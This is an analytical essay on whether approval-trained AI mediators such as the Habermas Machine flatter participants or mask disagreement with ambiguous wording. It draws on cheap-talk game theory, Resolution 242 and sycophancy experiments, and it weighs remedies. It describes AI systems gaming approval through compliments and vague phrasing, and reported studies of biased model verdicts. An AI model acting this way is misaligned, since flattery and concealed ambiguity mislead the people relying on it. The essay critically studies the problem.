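Nadia and Grace are two of the invented neighbours who disagreed about closing the high street to cars. Nadia wants it closed so her children can walk to school without breathing fumes. Grace runs a shop there and fears losing trade. Suppose each would rate a plain, accurate summary of the dispute 5 out of 7. Complimenting a reader's own side adds 0.8 points to her rating, complimenting the other side takes off 1, and praising everyone for caring about the street adds 0.4.

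| What the mediator writes | Nadia | Grace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Private notes, each complimenting its reader | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Joint text praising Nadia's side | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Joint text praising each side in turn | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Joint text praising everyone | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

A system selected for approval would write personal compliments in private and a general compliment in the joint text. Flattery is less rewarding here because everyone reads the same text, but it is still rewarded.

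Having to please several audiences at once restrains personal compliments only because they annoy the other side more than they please their target. If reading praise for the other side lowered approval by 0.3 points instead of 1, a text that praised each side in turn would score 5.5 with both women and become the best joint text.

Joint reading also discourages flattery less when one side is larger, because average approval favours that side. With three people on Nadia's side and two on Grace's, praise for Nadia's side would score higher than the plain summary, so joint reading would discourage only flattery of Grace's side. The line praising everyone would still score highest.

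The result changes under a rule that considers only the most dissenting participant, which Tessler and colleagues say the developers of the Habermas Machine's predecessor also tried. Under that rule, praise for Nadia's side would lose to the plain summary however many people were on each side, because the praise leaves Grace at 4.0. The general compliment would win under either rule.

### When a second listener makes a speaker more truthful

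Telling people welcome news, such as that most others agree with them, can also be flattery. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) works out when a second listener makes a speaker more or less truthful about such things. "Cheap talk" means claims that a speaker can make without effort or penalty, that bind nobody and that can't be verified.

In one model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true. Two listeners don't know, and each would act differently depending on the answer. In private, a listener can rely on the speaker only if telling the truth benefits the speaker in both situations. In public, the listeners can rely on the speaker only if the speaker's total gains from telling them both the truth at least equal the total losses in each situation.

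Suppose a mediator has read all the residents' opinions and reports whether most of them want the street closed or want to keep the cars. Nadia gives 3 more points of approval if the report says they want it closed, and Grace gives 2 more if it says they want to keep the cars. Each woman also takes off a point if the report is false, perhaps because it doesn't match what her neighbours have told her. The table shows what the mediator gains by telling the truth instead of lying.

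| What most residents want | From Nadia | From Grace | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Keep the cars | −2 | 3 | 1 |

In private, the mediator would lie to Nadia when the residents want cars, and to Grace when they don't. In public, the mediator does better by telling the truth in both situations. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that would like lenders to believe its profits are high and its trade union to believe they are low. Neither audience can trust what the firm says in private, but both may be able to trust a public announcement.

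The second listener can also have the opposite effect, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A referee may be less honest in a letter that the job applicant will read. Heads of state who negotiate in public may posture for voters at home. If a speaker has a strong enough reason to mislead one listener, the other may learn nothing from a public statement, even though they could have relied on a private one.

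Farrell and Gibbons proved that a speaker with reason to be honest with each listener in private also has reason to be honest in public. That may not hold in more complex settings. McLean (2008) allowed three kinds of speaker instead of two in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, and found cases where communication works in private but no public statement is credible.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the original model on 48 Princeton students playing for money. A sender who reveals nothing would tell the truth about half the time. In the mutual discipline game, senders told the truth 43 per cent of the time when speaking only to one listener, 63 per cent when speaking only to the other, and 94 per cent when speaking to both together. In the subversion game, adding a second listener reduced truth-telling from 97 to 80 per cent, a smaller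 fall than the theory predicts.

The listeners were less reliable than the senders. In one game, having a friendly listener present gave the sender a reason to be honest, and 92 per cent of the messages were true. The other listener, whose interests conflicted with the sender's, acted on the messages only 17 per cent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think these students focused on their own conflict with the sender and ignored the friendly listener. People reading a group statement might likewise distrust an honest text, or trust a dishonest one, because they misjudge how the other readers affect the writer's incentives.

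### How well the model fits a mediator

Several of the assumptions fit a consensus generator. It has access to opinions that its readers haven't seen, it gives up nothing by making a claim, and if it is selected for average approval, it adds up its readers' reactions much as the model's speaker does.

The mediator's honesty depends on the point that Nadia and Grace deduct for a false report. If they rate only how welcome the news is, the totals in the last column become 1 and −1. The mediator would then report that most residents want the street closed, whatever the residents had written, because Nadia gives more points for good news than Grace does. Addressing two people at once doesn't make a system accurate if their ratings don't reward accuracy, but it does reduce the penalty needed to keep the system honest. A false report would have to lose 3 points with Nadia alone or 2 with Grace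 alone, but only 1 in total when both read it.

Participants can impose part of that penalty, since each can check how a joint text describes her own opinion. Grace would notice if the text claimed that shopkeepers welcomed the closure, but she wouldn't see the same claim in a private message to Nadia.

The model fits group statements worst on the question of what earns the reward. In the model, words affect the speaker only through what listeners come to believe and do. Farrell and Gibbons contrast this with company accounts, where reporting higher profits impresses investors but also raises the tax bill directly, whatever the tax authority believes. A group statement is more like the accounts, because participants rate the text itself. The model's listeners ignore a speaker who would make the same claim whatever the truth was, but Grace might enjoy a compliment and rate it highly even if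 she suspects that the mediator would have written it about anyone.

The model also leaves out reputation, which might restrain a mediator that the same people use repeatedly.

Farrell and Gibbons also describe a speaker who stays "inscrutable". A boss has decided which of two employees to promote. The disappointed employee will leave if the boss announces the choice, but both may stay if they don't know and each has about an even chance, so the boss prefers to reveal nothing. An approval-seeking mediator could do the same by writing a statement that leaves both Nadia and Grace hopeful.

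### Pleasing opposed readers with the same words

A writer has several ways to please opposed readers in one text. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Method | Sentence | Why both might approve |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "The high street should work better for everyone." | It asks nothing of either of them. |
| Praise for values both sides claim | "We all care about our children and our local shops." | Neither would deny it. |
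| A compliment for each side in turn | "Parents have spoken up for their children, and shopkeepers have kept this street alive." | Each may like her own half more than she dislikes the other. |
| A phrase that each reads her own way | "The council should remove unnecessary traffic." | Nadia counts shoppers' cars as unnecessary, while Grace counts only through traffic. |

Nadia and Grace know they still disagree about cars after reading the first three, but after reading the last one, each may think the group has accepted her position. The mediator gains much of the advantage of private messages, because each woman interprets the same words differently and likes what she thinks they mean. Having everyone read the same text doesn't restrain this kind of flattery unless the readers compare their interpretations.

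A researcher could detect false agreement by asking each participant separately what the statement commits the group to. If two participants, Nadia and Grace, both endorse a statement about traffic but disagree about whether it still lets customers drive to the shop, their endorsements don't amount to agreement.

### The missing word in Resolution 242

Diplomats use such phrases deliberately. Five months after the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242 (1967)*, which called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories".

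They did so with different understandings, as the official record, the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967), shows. Before the vote, India's delegate said his country read the text as requiring withdrawal from all the territories, which he listed as Sinai, Gaza, the Old City of Jerusalem, the land west of the Jordan and the Syrian territory. He allowed for adjustments that both sides accepted. Israel's foreign minister, who took part without a vote, replied that India was reading in words the negotiators had deliberately excluded. France's delegate pointed to the equally authentic French version, "des territoires occupés", which he thought left no doubt about withdrawal. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, called the wording clear and added that each delegation spoke only for itself.

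The case involved no flattery, but it shows how little a unanimous vote can reveal about a disputed phrase. A consensus generator judged on endorsement would have received the highest possible score for this text.

Before the vote on Resolution 242, Syria's delegate objected to the vague wording, saying that the call for withdrawal was almost worthless without a deadline or a procedure. Governments and lawyers have argued about the resolution's missing words ever since. Ambiguity can also favour whichever side is content with the existing situation, since the other side can't use the text to demand a change. In the high street dispute, it favours Grace's side, because the cars stay if nobody defines unnecessary traffic.

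The defence of the vague wording is that a clearer text might have won no agreement. France's delegate said he would have preferred more explicit wording, but that the clearer drafts couldn't get enough support. Negotiators later used the resolution as a basis for talks that led to Israel's peace treaties with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994.

*What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?* argues more generally that an ambiguous agreement can invite further dialogue if the parties deal reasonably with the unclear parts. It draws on the bargaining that followed the Dayton agreement on Bosnia, the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland and the first Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestinians. In RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018), the political analyst Mikhail Troitskiy adds the condition that all sides should consent to the ambiguity,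 as a way to end talks on good terms and avoid escalating the conflict.

That condition is hard to meet in caucus mediation. The delegates in New York had heard one another's interpretations and knew what they were leaving open. Nadia hasn't read Grace's opinion, so she can't knowingly agree to leave "unnecessary traffic" undefined. A mediator could be honest about the ambiguity by adding to the statement that the group hasn't decided whether customers' cars count. This would probably reduce approval of the statement somewhat, because each woman would learn that she hadn't won.

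### Larger groups and blander statements

Tessler and colleagues warn that statements may become vague and bland as groups grow larger and more diverse. This is a conjecture, because their experiments used groups of no more than five people and produced informative statements.

Whether a larger audience alone would make statements vaguer depends on how the system chooses them. Suppose that any concrete sentence has a 5 per cent chance of putting off each member, independently of the others. The chance that it puts off nobody is 77 per cent in a group of five, but about 0.6 per cent in a group of 100. A system that needs everyone's approval would therefore have to delete nearly every concrete sentence for the larger group. A system that maximises average approval could keep them, because the expected share of members who accept each sentence is 95 per cent whatever the group's size.

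Diversity is a bigger problem for averaging. If the thousand people include parents, shopkeepers, bus drivers and delivery companies, fewer concrete proposals will please most of them, and a vague statement like "the high street should work better for everyone" has a better chance of winning. Similarly, in the earlier illustration of selection in a group, the compliments that survived averaging were those that pleased everybody.

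Tessler and colleagues propose dividing large groups. A thousand residents might sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. The early statements would need to please only a few people, and people could inspect them to see where a point had disappeared. But the final text would have been selected for approval three times, and a specific point could be dropped each time. Nobody seems to have tested whether the result would be more or less bland than a single statement for all thousand.

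### Models that serve more than one person

Most assistants are trained to please one person at a time. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when such assistants affect other people, for example when a family shares an account or an assistant negotiates for its owner. It sorts 118 instances of risk into five kinds: confusing who said what, leaking private information, coordinating groups badly, obeying the wrong person, and disrupting relationships.

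Flattery isn't one of the five, but this tells us little about mediators. Chen and colleagues excluded systems that weren't built around a single user, which would normally rule out a consensus generator trained on a group's ratings. The review is more relevant to mediators that developers make by prompting an ordinary chatbot. Such a chatbot usually has one input slot for "the user", and its training compresses people's preferences into a single score.

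Some of the failures described in Chen and colleagues' review would also damage a group statement. Assistants merged the beliefs and vocabulary of different speakers. Some assistants negotiating for one person made concessions when the other side pressed them, which suggests that an assistant may accommodate whoever is talking to it, even at the expense of the person it represents. Assistants that planned group trips missed some travellers' preferences and served some people better than others. In the studies they reviewed, Chen and colleagues found no demonstrated method for reliably turning several people's preferences and negotiated limits into a plan that was both workable and fair.

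Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, tested what a model does when pleasing its user means that someone else loses. For each of 100 factual questions, they told four models that the user and a friend had bet on the answer, with one giving the right answer and the other a wrong one, and asked who had won. Each person was right in half the bets. The researchers varied whose answer came first and repeated every prompt 50 times. The percentages below are averages over the two orders.

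| Model | User is right but loses | User is wrong but wins | Share of all bets the user wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 6% | 18% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 21% | 53% |
| Mistral Large | 15% | 6% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17% | 3% | 43% |

Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Mistral and Claude favoured the friend. The bias towards the friend disappeared when the researchers removed the bet and had the user ask "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" about a single answer. Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that human feedback had taught Mistral and Claude to be fair to third parties and that the models overdid it, but the researchers didn't test this.

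The experiment is only indirect evidence about mediators. The friend never reads the verdict, so the model has one person to please. The questions have right answers, unlike most questions that divide a group, and all four models are old. The experiment does show that a model can behave differently when someone else stands to lose, and that it can overcorrect. A mediator that overcorrected might concede too much to the side its draft seemed to disadvantage.

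In another version of the bet, which is closer to mediation, the disagreement was between two friends of the user. Gemini and Mistral still favoured whichever friend's answer came second, while Claude and GPT-4o showed no significant preference. In the bets between user and friend, order affected all four models, and Gemini awarded the bet to a mistaken user about twice as often when the user's answer came last. A consensus generator also receives its participants' opinions in some order. If Grace's opinion comes last, the statement might lean towards her because of its position, not because the system is seeking her approval. Researchers who want to measure flattery would need to shuffle the opinions first.

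## What does flattery do to the group's agreement and judgment?

People agreed with one another more after a session with the Habermas Machine than before. Either an honest or a flattering mediator could produce that result. But experiments on private advice suggest that when a chatbot takes someone's side, that person can become surer that they are right and less willing to make peace.

### How opinions changed

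Before and after each session, participants rated how much they agreed with a claim about each question, such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues scored each group by the gap between the share who agreed with the claim and the share who disagreed. A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and one that splits three to two scores 20.

The average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in three sets of participants. The score rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, so a rise of eight points equals about one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first set, and by similar amounts in the other two.

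Agreement stayed the same among another 372 people, in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. However, these people wrote no critiques and couldn't reply to one another, so the comparison shows that mediated sessions changed agreement more than silent reading did, but not that they changed it more than a conversation would have.

Participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent of rounds and hadn't changed in 60.3 per cent. Yet in 66.6 per cent of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 26.9 per cent of rounds, people reported no change of view but preferred the group's words to their own. The statement may have put their view better than they had in five minutes of writing, or it may have made them sound wiser and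 kinder.

Human mediators may have had a similar effect. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may be the cause. But participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, so either statement could have changed their opinions. The human mediators were also paid to win approval, so they may have flattered participants too.

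### Common ground, persuasion or a pleasing text

At least three explanations could account for the results, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Private positions on the issue | Knowledge of other members' views | If someone cuts the compliments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members found real common ground | May stay the same | Improves | Endorsement holds up |
| The arguments persuaded people | Move, including among outsiders who read the statement | May or may not improve | Positions still move |
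| A pleasing text hid the disagreement | Stay the same, or soon move back | Doesn't improve | Endorsement falls |

The rise in agreement is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation that the text merely pleased people. Participants rated the claim about taxes separately from the group statement, so they could have strongly endorsed a statement that only hid their disagreement without changing how they rated the claim.

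But flattery might also change people's positions. Someone who reads that the group respects her side may feel freer to compromise, or may give a more conciliatory rating after a pleasant hour. Tessler and colleagues found that the other members' initial positions had more influence on a person's final position when that person endorsed the final statement more strongly. They conclude that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. A disarming compliment could produce the same pattern. So could good arguments, if the people they persuaded then liked the statement more.

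The virtual citizens' assembly provides the best evidence of persuasion. On five of its nine questions, people's views tended to shift in the same direction whichever group they were in. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. If each statement had merely soothed its own group, separate groups would have had no obvious reason to shift the same way.

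This analysis was also exploratory, and the evidence was marginal for three of the five questions. A slant in the machine's statements could have moved every group in the same direction, but Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards a claim when their statements leaned further towards it. Their measure wouldn't detect a subtler influence. For example, a text that calls its readers compassionate might make them more lenient towards prisoners and asylum seekers, though that flattery would be less likely to explain why support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 per cent.

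### What flattering advice does to one person

The best-known evidence of harm comes from three experiments with 2,405 people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had about 1,600 of them imagine being in a quarrel in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. The other 800 recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns.

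In the live conversations, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received approval.

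People trusted the approving chatbot more than the non-approving one and were more willing to use it again. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they rated the two as equally objective.

These experiments can't show how much of the difference flattery caused, because Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies only with disapproving ones. Perhaps the approving replies made people stubborn or the disapproving ones made them contrite. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as approval.

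Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later found milder results in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise. But part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may be due to the disapproving replies.

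The strongest evidence that flattery does not generally harden opinions comes from an experiment on decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. People first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

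The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings who used it made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect in either direction. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

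Conlon and Schwardmann think even one-sided advice contained points people had missed. The ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate in tasks with a right answer, which supports this explanation. So flattery pulled people towards their original leanings, but the information from the ordinary chatbot had a larger effect.

### Confidence without discovery

Advice can also mislead people through which evidence it includes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this with a game in which people try to work out a hidden rule about three-number sequences. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even.

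Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If her rule allows 20 sequences and the true rule allows 200 (these numbers are invented), a random example is ten times as likely to be 8-10-12 under her rule as under the true one. If she starts at even odds, two such examples would raise the odds for her wrong guess to 100 to 1. Her reasoning would be sound if the examples were random, but the chatbot chose them to fit her guess.

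Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. Suppose people choose guesses in proportion to how plausible they find them, and the chatbot then draws examples that fit each guess. Averaged over all those guesses and examples,

average belief in a rule after the new example = belief in that rule before it

Many people together therefore get no closer to the truth. Each individual, however, tends to become more confident in whatever they guessed first.

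In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with versions of GPT-5.1:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even sequences | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions on examples, but told to praise the person | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot without special instructions raised people's confidence about as much as the openly sycophantic versions did. The version told to praise people was no worse than the default at helping them find the rule, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the compliments. But the group with random examples had the most dropouts, which could have inflated its success rate.

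A consensus generator also selects what its readers see. When Nadia reads that her neighbours want children to breathe clean air on the way to school, she may take this as a fair sample of what they wrote. But if the simulated election picked that draft partly because it predicted she would like it, the sentence is weaker evidence about her neighbours' views than she thinks. She could become more confident that her neighbours agree with her even though every sentence in the statement is true.

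### How other people seem afterwards

Flattery may also affect how people feel about talking to one another. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The sycophantic AI had made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, and this seemed to account for part of the difference in satisfaction.

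A single conversation had a small effect of the same kind. In another of their studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough.

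This could matter when people have to meet after an AI has mediated between them. If Nadia and Grace each feel that the mediator understood them perfectly, they may find the residents' meeting hard work and see less need for it. The effects were small, though, and came from conversations about private life, not from reading a statement about traffic.

The appeal of flattery also seems to depend on the subject. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI on personal problems, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People might therefore rate flattery more highly in a family dispute than in a debate about taxes.

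### Would a joint statement harden positions or soften them?

A group statement should be less likely than private advice to harden people's views, partly because it normally has to include the other side. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which they suggest may be why people became less willing to repair their conflicts. They also found that a warm, human-like style changed neither this willingness nor how right people felt. The harm came from approving of what the person had done. A statement that calls everyone thoughtful but reports both sides' reasons is warm without giving that approval.

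The danger is greater where a mediator deals with people separately. Students who used Bergen and Kraus's more affirming AI to prepare for a dispute came to rate the issues as more important, which could make those issues harder to trade. An ambiguous joint text, such as the call to remove "unnecessary traffic", could have a similar effect if it leaves Nadia and Grace less prepared to compromise at the next meeting.

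In the decision experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was sycophantic and still brought people's choices closer together, so the convergence in the Habermas Machine's groups isn't evidence that the machine doesn't flatter. Extra sycophancy removed that convergence in the experiment, so the machine's groups might even have converged by more than eight points if its statements had flattered them less.

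An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving similar groups different texts written from the same opinions:

- a faithful statement
- the same statement with compliments added
- a version in which compliments replace some of the reasons
- the original opinions, with no statement

Members would rate their positions and their confidence in them before reading the statement, immediately afterwards and a month later. They would also say what they think the other members believe and whether they would meet to settle the details. If adding compliments made people more willing to meet and no worse at judging each other's views, the compliments would be harmless or even useful. If people became more confident and less willing to meet, the flattery would be hardening their positions. A rise in agreement that disappeared within a month would suggest that the statement had only hidden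 the dispute.

Most of these data don't exist for the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues measured positions only just before and just after the discussions, so the results can't show how long the new agreement lasted. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra points out in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that they also didn't measure whether participants came to respect, trust or empathise with one another. Without those measurements, he argues, it is hard to tell whether the machine encourages democratic engagement or creates an illusion of consensus.

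In a survey reported in Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. These answers are reassuring, but successful flattery wouldn't feel like pressure, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't rate the approving AI as less objective. Asking participants to describe the other side's reasons would be a better check than asking whether they had learned any.

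### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics would object to the machine even if it never flattered anyone. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation but argues that a machine that generates consensus raises questions about what kind of agreement it produces and whom that agreement includes.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, go further and argue that the machine's designers misread Habermas, for whom consensus is a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not its goal. Roughly, people who argue in earnest have to assume that good reasons could bring them to agree, whether or not they ever do. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the machine's procedure "deliberation without citizens" because participants rank statements and never answer one another. They say that when someone changes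 position, it is because of a calculation of what people will accept, not an argument between equals. They would rather strengthen parties, unions and social movements, which can bring conflicts into the open.

This objection's point about calculation is only partly convincing. Participants wrote the reasons that went into the statements, and a reason can persuade Grace even if a machine passes it on. But the machine chose which reasons reached her based on predicted approval, and she could reply only by sending it a critique. An unwelcome argument that might have changed her mind in a conversation could have lost the simulated election before she read it.

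The designers reply that people can find common ground without all holding the same view. Tessler and colleagues wrote in their original paper that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement". In their 2026 paper, they add that a statement could set an agenda by recording where the group agrees and disagrees. People might also accept an outcome as legitimate without agreeing with its content, which political theorists call meta-consensus. The designers regard the machine's statements as proposals for people to revise or reject, not as binding decisions.

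This is a good answer to the claim that a consensus generator must suppress conflict. Nadia and Grace could both endorse a statement that they disagree about customers' cars. But the 2026 paper describes the statements in the original experiments as expressions of shared values, in the form "We believe...", so those experiments provide little evidence of how well the machine would record a dispute. Its training also doesn't specifically reward recording one. An honest account of the disagreement wins only if the reward model predicts that people will rank it above a text that makes them sound united.

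If the goal is settled disagreement, success would be better measured by whether the group's members agree about what still divides them than by an eight-point rise in agreement. A group could deliberate well even if its members all kept the same positions.

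## What reduces flattery without making the mediator useless?

No voting rule that respects unanimous preferences can reject flattery that everyone enjoys. Suppose a consensus generator has written an accurate statement on the voting age. A second version adds a line calling the five participants a thoughtful group, and everyone rates it one point higher. A third version praises only the three supporters, who each add a point, while the other two, Derek and Joan, each take one off.

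| Statement | Amira | Callum | Priya | Derek | Joan | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Praises everyone | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Praises the supporters | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 | 3 |

The version that praises everyone beats the accurate one whether the winner is chosen by average approval, by the least satisfied person's rating, or by an election, which it wins five votes to none. Giving Derek and Joan extra votes wouldn't change the result, because they also prefer the version that praises everyone. The rule does matter when the praise is one-sided, as in the high street example. The version that praises the supporters would lose to the accurate one only if the least satisfied person's rating decided.

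The limit applies only to flattery that pleases everybody, and Yu and Rau's experiments suggest that people often dislike heavy praise. Every voter is more likely to accept a mild compliment. To remove mild compliments, an operator has to change which drafts reach the vote, what question the participants answer, or who judges the drafts. Bergen and Kraus changed the drafts by rewriting their AI's instructions, after which only 16.8 per cent of its messages affirmed the student.

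### Voting rules that protect the smaller side

Chooi and colleagues would give every minority a veto in proportion to its size. Their guarantee builds on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition of participants blocks a draft if all its members prefer a large enough set of other drafts. The share of the generator's output in that set must be greater than

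1 − the coalition's share of the group + ε

where ε is a small margin of error. The core consists of the drafts that no coalition blocks. If ε is zero, 30 per cent of a group can block any draft that they all rank below more than 70 per cent of what the generator writes.

To find such a draft, Chooi and colleagues' algorithm first samples many drafts. It then picks a random participant, removes the draft that person likes least, and repeats this with another random participant until one draft is left.

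In a simpler version, each of the five people discussing the voting age vetoes one of six drafts. Suppose two drafts praise the supporters and four are neutral. Derek and Joan veto the two that praise the supporters. Amira, Callum and Priya like those two best, so they veto three neutral drafts, and the fourth wins. Under the Schulze method, a draft that praises the supporters would have won by three votes to two.

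But if three of the six drafts had praised the supporters, Derek and Joan would have run out of vetoes and one of those drafts would have won. Their protection depends, then, on how many of the generator's drafts flatter the majority. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest that a base model might provide a neutral enough mix, because base models seem more politically moderate than those with further training.

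The veto can't remove a compliment that everyone likes. If each plain draft has a copy that adds only such a compliment, every participant would strike out the plain draft before the copy, so a plain draft could never be the last one left.

Chooi and colleagues proved that the number of drafts and vetoes needed doesn't grow with the number of participants, but it can still be large. For a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent certainty, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts, whereas the Habermas Machine's simulated election uses 16. A personalised reward model could supply that many vetoes, but the guarantee would then hold only for the model's predictions of what people want.

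Far fewer drafts were enough in simulations, where GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds. Chooi and colleagues applied each voting rule to 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the smallest ε at which no coalition of the full 100 would block the winner. Lower scores are better. On abortion, a veto rule scored 0.0008, the Schulze method 0.0108, and a statement picked at random 0.0609. Because the Schulze method also scored low, the veto is more useful for guarding against an unusually bad result than for improving the typical statement.

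The simulations also give a reason not to drop voting altogether. A language model that read the 20 statements on abortion and wrote its own scored 0.0055 with a mixed population. When all the voters were conservatives, it scored 0.2313, worse than picking at random, while the veto rule scored 0.0013.

### Several statements instead of one

A system has less incentive to be vague when it doesn't have to please everyone with a single statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that returns a slate of statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint and representing an equal share of the participants.

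Suppose 100 residents discuss the high street and the slate has five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. The process looks for a statement that a group of 20 residents would all rate highly, judging it by the lowest rating in the group. It assigns those 20 to the statement, then repeats the search among the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues call the resulting guarantee balanced justified representation. If any group of 20 or more residents would all rate some statement at least, say, 6, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate 6 or higher.

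The equal shares matter because readers may judge an opinion's popularity by the space it gets. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) point out in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* that a slate with one statement for a proposal and one against can be highly misleading when far more people hold one view. Their version gives each opinion space in proportion to the share of people who hold it.

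Fish and colleagues tried their process on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and matched each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100. Of the new sample, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Asking people whether a statement captures their view is less vulnerable to flattery than asking whether they agree with it. But people may still be more likely to say that a statement captures their view if it portrays them kindly.

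A slate could also encourage the mediator to flatter each bloc in its own statement, much as it can in private messages. If a joint statement complimented the parents who want the street closed, Grace might dislike the compliment, and her rating would count against it. In a slate, only the residents assigned to the parents' statement need to like it. Nobody seems to have tested whether slates have this effect. A slate also leaves the group without a single text to adopt, which is a serious drawback if the council wants to know what the residents have agreed.

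### Do critiques catch flattery?

Participants can say things in a critique that they can't express in a ranking. Derek can explain that when he wrote about voting however his dad told him to, he was giving a reason to keep the voting age at 18, and Joan can ask what happened to her point about turnout.

In the Habermas Machine's main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Tessler and colleagues ruled out the explanation that people simply value a text more once they have worked on it. In their experiment, everyone wrote critiques, but only one version of the machine received them. Participants still ranked that version's statements higher (coefficient 0.34, standard error 0.12, adjusted for length).

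Something in the critiques therefore made the statements more appealing. The critiques may have corrected errors and omissions, or shown the system what each person wanted to hear. The minority's weight increased after critiques, which fits either explanation. The revised drafts also go through another simulated election, so the system keeps a correction only if the reward model predicts that people will like the result.

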